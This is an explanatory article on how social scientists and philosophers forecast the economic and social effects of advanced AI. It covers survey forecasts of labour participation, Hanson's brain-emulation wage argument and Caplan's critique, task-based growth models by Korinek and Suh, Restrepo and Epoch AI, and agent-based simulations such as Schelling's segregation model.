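# Simulating the social consequences of advanced AI: what social scientists and philosophers can contribute to long-range forecasting

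## What it means to simulate a society that does not yet exist

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence able to do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Its social consequences are the changes in jobs, incomes, institutions and values that would follow from such systems. Social scientists and philosophers try to work these out beforehand by deducing them from economic theory, running simulated populations on computers, putting real people into role-plays, writing scenarios, analysing concepts and values, and asking experts for probabilities. They cannot test their conclusions the way an AI company tests a product, by giving it a thousand problems and counting the right answers, because the society of the 2040s does not exist yet. By the time it does, the decisions that shaped it will already have been made.

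### Four terms and one number

Writers on the future use the words "forecast", "scenario" and "simulation" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. The US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, helps to show the difference. It was 62.6% in 2025, and we can ask what it will be in 2050.

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range, that somebody can later score against the facts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from economists, people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, the general public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, puts the economists' forecast of the rate in 2050 at about 58% in its summary of the same name. The Congressional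 Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects roughly 62.2%. In 2050 anyone will be able to compare both figures with the actual rate.

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. The same economists also made one for a world in which AI progress has been "rapid" by 2030, meaning that AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks and outdo every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and that robots can help in any home or factory. For that world, the median economist put participation at 55% in 2050, with an 80% interval from 45.5% to 61%. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, but the survey closed in February 2026 and the field moves fast. If rapid progress does not arrive by 2030, nobody will be able to check the 55% forecast against what happened.

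If we treat the two figures as averages (they are medians, so this is only approximate), then 58 = 0.14 × 55 + 0.86 × *x*, where *x*, the participation rate expected without rapid progress, is about 58.5%. A reader who accepts the economists' view of the consequences but gives rapid progress an even chance should therefore forecast about 57%, only a point lower than the economists. A different view of how fast AI will progress changes this forecast little unless it comes with a different view of how AI affects work.

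Climate researchers have worked with scenarios for decades. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines a *scenario* as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on internally consistent assumptions about driving forces such as technology and prices, and distinguishes it from a prediction or forecast. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) adds that scenarios do not have likelihoods attached. For example, a scenario for the labour force participation rate might be that firms automate most office work by 2035, governments respond with a basic income, many people over fifty leave work for good, and only half of adults are in the labour force by 2050. Although this scenario is not presented as likely, a critic can still show that its parts do not fit together, for instance because the basic income depends on taxes from wages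 that no longer exist.

The term "scenario" is used in different ways. Karger and colleagues also call their rapid world a scenario, and they asked for its probability. A scenario need not have a probability, but if it does, it can serve as the condition in a conditional forecast.

A *simulation* works out a future step by step from stated starting conditions and rules. Newell, Simon and colleagues defined it in an encyclopedia entry as computing a system's path through time for given initial conditions and parameter values. In a computer simulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, the program calculates a system's state at time *t* + 1 from its state at *t*, and the system may be imaginary.

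A toy example shows the procedure. Suppose that each year 3% of the people in the labour force leave it and 4% of the people outside it enter. The participation rate falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 62.2% after one year, 61.9% after two, and 58.0% in 2050. If the yearly exit rate is 4% instead of 3%, the 2050 figure drops to 51.6%. The rates are made up and were chosen to land near the economists' forecast. That is a reason for caution, because a modeller who can freely choose two numbers can reach almost any answer. The exercise does provide a year-by-year path and some idea of how much the result depends on each assumption.

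People can simulate a society in this sense without a computer. An economist might deduce each step from a theory, or a group might play the roles of a government and its unions, turn by turn.

The toy case also holds its two rates fixed for 25 years, but in real societies such rates can change. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. GO-Science contrasts them with "futures thinking", which allows for change in the system itself and explores a widening range of outcomes. Advanced AI would plausibly change the system, which is the main reason economists' usual forecasting models are not enough on their own to forecast its social consequences.

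### One question for every method

Methods as different as an equation and a role-play are easier to compare when researchers use them all to answer the same question: if AI can do most paid cognitive work by 2030, what happens to employment, income and political power over the next twenty years?

The question is conditional, so an author can answer it with a forecast, a scenario or a simulation without claiming that the condition will come true. The condition is only that AI is able to do the work, and whether people would let it do so is part of the answer. The question includes political power because much of ordinary people's bargaining power depends on employers needing their labour and governments needing the taxes on it.

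### Capability, deployment, transformation

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three events that discussions of AI often treat as one. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define much as advanced AI is defined. *Capability* exists once a system can do a given thing, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people have built that capability into widely used products and ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, security or geopolitics are large enough to measure.

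Even a correct forecast of what AI can do leaves open whether it will be adopted, how it will affect employment, and who will benefit. Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2026 that by 2030 AI will do everything a paralegal does, as cheaply and as reliably, and is right. Paralegals are one of the occupations in Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario. Law firms may still hold back because insurers refuse to cover the work, courts insist on a human signature, or partners don't want to reorganise their offices. If firms do adopt it, legal work becomes cheaper. The number of paralegals could then fall because machines do the job, or hold steady because clients who could never afford a lawyer now hire one. The savings could go to the partners or to the clients.

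Writers on the subject cite electrification more than any other historical case. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. They are cautious about the analogy because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electric power could not do. The delay could therefore be much shorter for AI, but the argument doesn't show that it will be zero.

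It follows that two experts can seem to contradict each other when they do not. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, since the researcher is talking about capability and the economist about transformation. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review under human direction, and its authors do not present it as a systematic survey of the literature. The distinction does not depend on either point.)

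The survey evidence is consistent with this. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integration could delay real use. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, but the economists' forecasts for the economy stayed close to historical trends. Their written reasons included slow and uneven diffusion, an ageing population, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI does to an economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI improves. This result is useful, but it doesn't separate deployment from transformation. An economist who expects firms to adopt AI slowly could give the same forecast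 as one who expects fast adoption and plenty of new jobs.

The effects of AI are hard to identify even after deployment has begun. Karger and colleagues cite an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. They also cite a Danish study that found a similar fall but no link to whether the employer had adopted the technology.

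### What each discipline brings

The methods used so far come from only a few fields. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers typically forecast capability and economists economic transformation. They call for econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems to join in. They also want experts to make clear whether they disagree about facts, models or values. Each of these groups can address part of the running question about work.

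Economists have the most developed tools for studying employment and income. Given certain assumptions, they can work out what must happen to wages if machines become cheap substitutes for workers, and they can measure whether it is happening. But Karger and colleagues point out that under standard models, rapid technological change has an indeterminate effect on employment in the short run and a neutral effect in the long run, partly because automating some tasks makes other human tasks more valuable.

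Sociologists are better placed to judge whether a firm will adopt a tool at all, because they study how organisations change and who inside them gains or loses. Psychologists know something about when people trust a machine's advice, and about how losing a job affects a person beyond the lost pay. Political scientists can study power, including which groups get the rules they want and how a government might treat citizens whose wages it no longer needs to tax. Historians study the only completed transitions, such as electrification. They know how long it took and why, and can object when someone stretches the comparison with AI too far.

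Philosophers examine concepts that others take for granted, such as intelligence and work, and ethicists ask what would be good or fair. Both help in interpreting forecasts. A labor force participation rate of 55% could describe a country where people retire early on a comfortable income, or one where millions want work but have given up looking for it. A forecaster could predict the rate exactly without showing whether that future is one to aim for or avoid.

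### Avin's map of the tools

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), first published in January 2019, is an early survey of the available methods by Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. It covers methods ranging from Hollywood films to government evidence reviews and describes the strengths and weaknesses of each, which the table summarizes.

| Tool | Main strength | Main weakness |
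|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination, fairly open to new authors | Must entertain; drawn to extremes; no accountability for errors |
| Work within one discipline | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions; disagreement can paralyse the audience |
| Surveys | Some biases cancel out; a snapshot of current belief | Respondents often misunderstand; poor predictions |
| Interdisciplinary studies | A view of the whole; contact with policymakers | Groupthink; scope easily too narrow or too broad |
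| Evidence synthesis | Wide base of evidence, prepared for policy | Slow; the evidence is partial and changes fast |
| Extrapolation from data | Measurements that few people dispute | Feedback and sudden breaks spoil the trend |
| Participatory workshops | Public involvement and legitimacy | Costly; experts and stakeholders have little time |
| Interactive fiction and video games | Players can try out alternatives | The faults of fiction, plus limits of skill and budget |
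| Role-play scenarios | Stakeholders explore a future together | Depends on the expertise in the room and on the facilitator |

Avin concludes that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI. The tools can, however, widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer developments surprise them, and give them a common language for discussing which futures to seek. Avin acknowledges that the examples reflect personal familiarity, and the conclusion is a judgement from the literature rather than the result of a direct comparison of methods. It probably holds better for social transformation than for AI capability. Sarma and colleagues, who are skeptical of forecasts, think that trends in computing power and the regular gains from training larger models have real predictive value, but they offer nothing comparable for wages or political power.

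Avin's survey has no separate entry for computer models of whole populations, and it predates the language models that now play the simulated people in some of them. Avin was more concerned about the state of role-playing games. The existing ones about AI were mostly entertainment, and Avin knew of no participatory exercise on AI's long-term future, so the survey ends with a call for role-plays that are realistic, draw on data and bring different kinds of expertise together. Avin then helped to build one. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on the game, which had been tested at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 players.

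## Deducing a future society from economic theory

An economist can deduce a future society from theory by assuming that one new technology exists, leaving accepted theory unchanged, and working out what follows for wages, firms, cities and governments. A critic who dislikes the result has to identify the premise or step that is wrong.

### A world of copied minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has given the fullest example of deducing a future society from economic theory. Hanson (2009), in *The economics of brain emulations*, complained that technologists foresee particular inventions in some detail but rely on amateur intuitions about society to predict the effects. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, tried to do better at book length. The book assumes that engineers can build brain emulations, or "ems". They scan a human brain closely enough to record its cells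 and their connections, model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the model on a fast computer. The em then has the skills and habits of the person they scanned. The engineers need not understand how that person thinks, just as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine without knowing how it works.

Hanson's main rule is to hold the premise fixed and apply standard theory in one field after another until the results form a single consistent scenario. Where theory leaves something open, Hanson picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes the next step easier, so markets in the book are mostly competitive and lightly regulated. Another rule is to describe what is likely before what is desirable. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson argues that people can hardly discuss which way to push the future if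 they have little idea where it will go without a push. On which futures deserve the effort, Hanson reasons in an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that if the future merits a hundred books of scenarios, then any scenario with at least a 1% chance merits one.

The rule about open values can produce errors, because a simple value is not always a likely one. The chance of error also grows with the number of details. Twenty independent details that are each 80% likely have only about a 1% chance of all being right, and *The Age of Em* contains hundreds, including the height of buildings and the habits of lovers, so its complete picture is almost certainly wrong somewhere even if ems arrive. Single conclusions can be much more likely to be right, and the book's central one, about wages, needs only a handful of premises.

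### Why wages fall to the cost of a copy

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) made the argument two decades before the book, using the example of a contract lawyer who exists as software and is considering whether to copy herself.

1. An em can do the job of the human it came from. A copy of the lawyer can practise contract law from its first minute, with no childhood and no law school.
2. Another copy costs little more than the hardware and energy to run it. Somebody has to train the first lawyer, but all the copies share that expense.
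3. Factories can build the hardware quickly. Human workers take some twenty years to raise, whereas the supply of em lawyers can grow as fast as the supply of computers.
4. Some ems are willing to be copied for low pay. The lawyer might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, even if the copy starts out owing money for its own hardware. Most ems can refuse without changing the outcome, since the few who accept can fill the whole market.
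5. Nobody prevents it. The ems do not form a cartel, and governments do not jointly restrict copying.

Suppose em contract lawyers earn more than they cost to run. Somebody can then profit by making another copy, and each extra lawyer pushes the wage down a little until the profit is gone. Hanson explained to Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job then consists of the cost of the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

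In an invented example, if hardware and energy for each copy of a lawyer cost $0.50 an hour, and $200,000 of training serves 1,000 copies who each work 2,000 hours, training adds $0.10 an hour. The copies' wage settles a little above $0.60 an hour, and a human lawyer has to compete at that price, which is too low to live on.

Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once ems made from 1,000 different humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Humans who own shares or land could live well on them, because the economy grows very fast. Pay also becomes more equal among ems. Today an employer pays a premium for a gifted lawyer because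 gifted lawyers are rare, but a gifted em is as easy to copy as any other, so the em economy hires more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could stop the fall in wages, but argues that it would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. He may be right, but this is a political judgement, and standard economic theory is much less useful for assessing it than for assessing the other four premises.

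### Caplan's objection and others

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, accepted the technology for the sake of argument but disputed what Hanson deduced from it. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Econlib, 2016), Caplan objects that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard academic theory covers the choice. Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred unusually productive people and reasons about them by analogy with productive people today. Caplan asks why employers would not instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little private life. If employers did that and kept the copies as slaves, Caplan thinks at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong.

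Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the most productive workers today are the best available evidence about productive workers in the future. Threats of pain do not motivate today's most productive workers, and research on motivation finds such threats useful only for routine physical labour. Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80% of the claims on them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson excluded the misreadings and counted 63% as wrong by Caplan's judgment, or 31% after also excluding disagreements that came from Caplan's view of ems as docile.

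The audit shows how much of the book depends on this one choice. Hanson has more evidence than Caplan, but most of it comes from people who can quit. Caplan points out that employers who hurt free workers lose them, so we can infer little from the rarity of the practice today about how employers would treat workers who cannot leave. Neither economist has evidence from the conditions being forecast.

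Whether ems are enslaved or free, however, makes little difference to wages. A slave em costs its owner the price of its hardware, and a free em in a competitive market earns about the same, so human lawyers lose their jobs either way. But the difference matters a great deal for the ems themselves, and for everything the book says about their friendships, religion and politics.

Other critics, whose objections Hanson collects in *Social Science Critics*, doubted that ems would stay human enough for social science to apply. Rafal Smigrodzki argued that beings who can study their own minds and test changes on millions of copies would soon redesign themselves. J. Storrs Hall noticed that Hanson had to rule this out, since existing studies of humans apply only if ems remain like us. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, thought that Hanson's ems were more rational than people, and that emulated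 humans might not accept a short life of work.

Hanson answers that the brain is a huge legacy system that wasn't designed to be easily modified, so big improvements will come slowly. He also argues that economic models should apply to ems, because they describe real people reasonably well even though they assume selfish agents who never forget or make mistakes. This is a good defence of using supply and demand, but a poor one of the claim that ems will tend to be married and religious, which relies on correlations among present-day humans. If anything, redesign would strengthen the wage argument, because an engineer who could strip a mind down to what a job requires would make labour even cheaper.

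Events have weakened Hanson's premise more than his critics did. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, but AI not based on brain scans has advanced rapidly, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His wage argument doesn't depend on ems, since it requires only workers that are cheap to copy. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* had already applied it to machines in general. In that paper's growth model, computers at first do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and human wages rise because the computers make the remaining human work more valuable. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall.

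### An economy made of tasks

When do wages stop rising and start to fall? Economists study this by dividing jobs into tasks. A paralegal finds precedents, checks citations and calms anxious clients, and a machine may learn one of these long before another. A *production function* is a formula for how much an economy produces from given inputs. In a *task-based* production function, the inputs are amounts of completed tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use one that, with tasks numbered from 0 to 1, looks like this:

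Y = A × [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, *A* is general productivity, and *y*(*i*) is the amount of task *i* that gets done. People can do every task, and machines can also do the tasks that technology has made automatable. For those tasks, *y*(*i*) is the sum of human and machine work.

The important symbol is σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, firms increase their relative use of the cheaper task by about σ%. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and a large supply of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. For example, a million free legal memos do not help a client who needs somebody to appear in court.

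If σ is 0.5 and both *A* and the total supply of labour are 1, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 1 / ∫ (1/*y*(*i*)) d*i*, an average that depends most on the scarcest tasks. Before any automation, people divide their labour evenly across tasks, so every *y*(*i*) is 1 and output is 1.

Now let machines do a share *s* of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Those tasks drop out of the integral, because 1/*y*(*i*) is zero for them. The people who used to do them move to the tasks that remain, so each of these gets 1/(1−*s*) units of labour. The integral is (1−*s*) × (1−*s*), and output is

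Y = 1/(1−s)²

When half the tasks become free, output rises to 4 times its original level, and when nine tenths become free, it rises to 100 times that level. Since the machines cost nothing, all the output goes to workers, and the average wage rises by the same factor.

If people cannot move to other tasks, output rises to only 1/(1−*s*) times its old level, which is 2 times when *s* is one half and 10 times when *s* is nine tenths. When *s* is one half, those still employed earn four times their old wage and the other half of the workforce earns nothing. The same technology can therefore enrich everyone or leave half the workforce with no wages, depending on whether displaced workers can move into other jobs, such as from paralegal to nurse.

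The elasticity matters just as much. The table repeats the calculation for three values; 0.61 is the default in GATE, a model described below.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers move | Half free, workers cannot move | Nine tenths free, workers move | Nine tenths free, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 18 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 100 times | 10 times |
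| 0.61 | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 345 times | 35 times |

Nobody has measured this elasticity for an economy in which machines do nine tenths of today's tasks. Changing its assumed value from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the final result from 100 times to 18 times.

Free machines are unrealistic. If the elasticity is still 0.5 but all the machines together can do four times as much work as all the people, the wage rises from 1 to a peak of about 2.6 as automation spreads. It peaks when machines can do a little over half of the tasks, then falls back to 1 by the time they can do four fifths. Output is then 5, and workers receive only a fifth of it. Beyond that point, people and machines are interchangeable at the margin, so nobody will pay a person more than it costs to rent the equivalent machine.

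More machines would postpone the point at which human labour stops being scarce. If machines had nine times the capacity of the human workforce, people would stay scarce until machines could do nine tenths of the tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which makes human labour less scarce, and the accumulation of capital, which makes it scarcer, and the wage depends on which is ahead.

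### Where recent models disagree

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all with an elasticity of 0.5. In "business as usual", machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise forever. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do everything after 20 years or after 5. Wages collapse before that point in both, after about three years in the faster one, and growth settles at 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse at first, but capital accumulates until labor is scarce again, and wages recover from about the ninth year.

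The four scenarios have the same productivity parameters. They differ only in the speed of automation and the supply of tasks that machines cannot yet do, and these differences determine whether wages grow or collapse. In Korinek and Suh's model, the new jobs that economists often say technology creates do not help once machines can do all the elementary tasks, because each new job is only a new combination of those tasks. Writing prompts for AI, for example, combines defining a goal and judging a result.

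Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, seems to reach a happier conclusion. The model assumes that some finite amount of computation can reproduce every kind of human work, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, without which growth eventually stalls, and *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or the arts, without which the economy can keep growing. Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. People may always do some of the supplementary work, because computation is more valuable in other uses.

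Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility". It also gives no reason to expect good pay, since people in supplementary jobs earn less than the computation needed to replace them would cost. If they earned more, somebody would replace them. Hanson's argument about wages is the same, except that ems take the place of computation.

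Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. If a group of workers withdrew into a zone without AGI and produced as people did in the past, they could earn their old wages, so a competitive economy outside would have to pay them at least that much. This result seems to conflict with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages collapse.

The two results use different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has workers but no computing machines. Korinek and Suh start with an economy like today's, in which machines already do 61% of tasks and make the remaining human work valuable. Their starting values imply a wage of 1.40, which full automation reduces to 0.50, a fall of nearly two thirds. In the same model, an economy with no machines would also pay 0.50. So the wage after AGI is far lower than today's, but no lower than in a world without machines, as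 Restrepo's proof requires.

The zone without AGI would not protect today's workers, because they need equipment as well as skill. In Korinek and Suh's model, the rent on capital roughly triples, from 0.16 to 0.50, because owners can now use their machines for everything. Workers in the zone would have to pay that rent too. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof assumes computation and human skill are the only scarce resources, and that it fails if the zone has to compete for others. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because AGI would also expand the supply of things like energy. However, when Korinek and Suh add a factor whose supply is fixed, such as minerals, and which receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour loses its scarcity value after about 25, even under business as usual. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has argued that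 wages could even drop below subsistence if the number of AI workers grows much faster than physical capital that is slow to build, such as railways.

Labour's share of income falls to zero in Restrepo's model and rises in Hanson's, though the two economies are nearly the same. The results differ because Hanson counts ems as workers who earn wages, while Restrepo counts the machines as property whose income goes to an owner. Whether labour's share rises or falls therefore depends on a legal and moral decision about what an artificial worker is.

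How much growth to expect is a separate argument. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, describes a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. It uses a task function like the one above and combines the tasks with physical capital and a fixed factor such as land. Users can assume either that displaced workers move freely to other tasks or that none of them do.

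In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, with the default settings, world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, which economists call explosive, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added obstacles: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who never change tasks. With all of these included, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

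They contrast this with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted in 2024 that AI would add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 2% if only 1% of tasks became free. Acemoglu's estimate covered the AI of the time and a single decade, so it is more relevant to the history of the debate than to the present argument about advanced AI. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI takes over and how cheaply. A better theory of growth would not settle that disagreement, because it is about technology and adoption.

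GATE's record so far gives reasons for caution. According to Potlogea and Ho, the model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion promised over several years for OpenAI's Stargate project, and they are not sure why the gap is so large. They also consider the default figure of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The estimates are too high partly because a benevolent planner makes every investment decision in the model, with full knowledge of how automation will unfold unless the user adds uncertainty, and partly because software can replace people in all tasks without needing robots. Other omissions, such as progress in technologies other than AI, lower the estimates. Epoch AI recommends reading the results as a qualitative description of the dynamics, which is sensible but means we cannot use them to judge whether to expect 5% growth or 25%.

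*The Age of Em* describes an economy that doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which is far faster than even GATE's highest figures. Hanson infers this rate from how quickly factories could copy themselves and from the two earlier jumps in growth, when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. Caplan called it the book's "single craziest claim" and expected bottlenecks everywhere, starting with zoning laws. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before the earlier jumps. They could have, but two jumps are a small sample for estimating the size of a third. The task models give a precise version of Caplan's point. Any necessary task that still runs at human speed holds back the rest, and it does so more when the elasticity is lower.

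| Source | Decisive assumption | Growth | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Minds are cheap to copy and nobody restricts copying | Doubling every month | Near the cost of hardware |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Machines never run out of tasks to learn | About 2% a year | Rise forever |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Collapse |
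| Restrepo | Computation can replace any work and grows without limit | Matches the growth of computation | Positive, but capped by the cost of computation |
| *GATE* | Investment keeps expanding what AI can do | Above 20% a year at 30% of tasks | Part of one household's income |
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | AI takes over few tasks in a decade | Under 2% in total over ten years | Little change |

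### The running question under two assumptions

If AI can do most paid cognitive work by 2030, the effects on employment, income and political power will depend most on what is left for people to do.

Suppose first that a long tail of tasks resists automation, including much physical work and jobs that customers or the law require a person to do. This is close to Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario. If the burst of automation comes around 2030, office workers move into the remaining occupations and wages fall sharply. Capital then accumulates, and towards 2040 labour becomes scarce enough relative to it for wages to grow again. By 2050 most adults could have jobs with rising pay, though many would be doing work that today's graduates would not have chosen. Employers would still need workers, so workers would keep much of their bargaining power, provided that it survived the decade of low wages.

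In the faster AGI scenario, robots and better software automate the remaining human tasks within about five years. Wages collapse around 2033 and do not recover. The economy doubles roughly every four years, so average income in 2050 is many times today's, but almost all income goes to the owners of machines. A household that lives on wages alone gets about a third of what it had before. Its members would gain nothing by striking, because their employers could rent machines for the same price.

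These dates come from illustrative simulations and could easily be off by a decade. The contrast between the two futures is more dependable, and it suggests watching pay in work that only people can do. If that pay keeps rising while AI spreads, the economy is still on the first path.

Restrepo adds that the second path might take longer because automating a task requires enough computers as well as the know-how. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations per second in 2023 and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, the computers of 2023 were equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison is crude, since most tasks need far less than a whole brain. If computation is the limit, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. Automation comes in sudden jumps if computers are plentiful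 and know-how is the limit, with high pay for people whose tasks machines can't yet do and abrupt losses for everyone else.

### Jobs, owners and governments

Employment, the first item in the running question, is largely missing from these models. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's supply the same amount of labour at any wage, and in GATE nobody weighs work against leisure. Real people whose wage fell by two thirds might retire, study, rely on relatives or claim benefits, and the labour force participation rate would depend on how many did so. A theorist could add this choice to the models, but would then need to know what people could live on besides wages.

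Whether a collapse in wages makes people poor depends on who owns the capital, which the models mostly assume away. GATE's planner serves a single representative household. Korinek and Suh's main model also has one, and it owns all the capital and does all the work, so a collapse in wages cannot make anyone poor because the same household receives the machines' earnings. In reality, many people own almost nothing except their ability to work. Restrepo does address this, and suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns.

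An economic theorem holds that a society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then letting markets work. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, objects that people whom AI has made powerful might use that power to resist redistribution. It compares them with the elites of some resource-rich countries, who can live off oil or minerals and do not need a productive, contented population. Ordinary citizens would have the least leverage to demand a universal income when it was easiest to afford. Citizens of poor countries might have no leverage at all, because the machines and their owners could be abroad, beyond the reach of local tax offices.

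Politics could also change the deductions at an earlier stage. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. Slowing automation also helps workers, but society forgoes a growing share of output. Both are choices for voters and legislators, and Korinek and Suh model the consequences but not who would make the choices.

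Hanson's humans depend on politics even more. They have no wages to fall back on, so their comfortable retirement lasts only as long as the ems respect their property. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they will, because ems would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' wealth, the chance in a single human year would be about 40%. The 0.5% is invented, but economic theory provides no better number.

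## Simulated populations: rule-following agents and language-model agents

The task models above assume that displaced workers either move freely into other jobs or don't move at all. Real workers can move, but not freely, and each person's move changes the options of the next. For example, laid-off paralegals who retrain as nurses fill vacancies, so those who retrain later may not find one. An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation that represents each person as an agent that follows rules. Social patterns emerge from the agents' interactions.

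### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The best-known example is a model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. A version small enough to check by hand has twelve people, six of type A and six of type B, on a board of sixteen squares. A person's neighbours are the people on the surrounding squares, including diagonals. Each person stays if at least half of their neighbours are of their own type, and otherwise moves to the first empty square, counting from the top left, where that would be true. Everyone gets one chance to move per round, in the same order every round.

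```
Start          After one round
.  B  A  .     B  B  A  A
B  A  B  A     B  B  A  A
A  B  A  B     B  B  A  A
.  A  B  .     .  .  .  .
```

At the start the types are thoroughly mixed, and eight of the twelve people are content. The four in the middle are not, because each has only three neighbours of their own type out of seven. The first, an A, moves to the top right corner. The B next door moves to the top left corner. The A at the left end of the third row, who had been content, has now lost one of two A neighbours and moves as well. Four more moves follow, and by the end of the round the board is two solid blocks.

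Every agent on the board would have accepted a neighbourhood that was half A and half B, and the rule includes no preference for blocks of a single type. The average share of neighbours of an agent's own type still rose from 48% to 80%. Four of the seven agents that moved had been content at the start and left only because others had.

Other starting boards and orders of moving give less tidy results, but clusters still form. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, cite the model as an example of what simulation is for, because it explains how segregation can arise, even though it doesn't copy any particular town. For the same reason, we cannot use it to determine how much of Chicago's segregation arose this way. Discrimination and income differences could produce the same map.

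### Workers moving between occupations

Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, applied the approach to the labour market. Their agents are workers who move between occupations instead of squares. Data on real job changes in the United States determine the links between occupations and their strength. In each step, some workers lose their jobs and employers open vacancies, so that every occupation gradually moves towards its size in an automation scenario. Unemployed workers apply for vacancies in linked occupations, and employers choose among the applicants at random. The researchers found that workers' prospects depend on which other occupations they can move to, as well as on how much of their own occupation machines take over.

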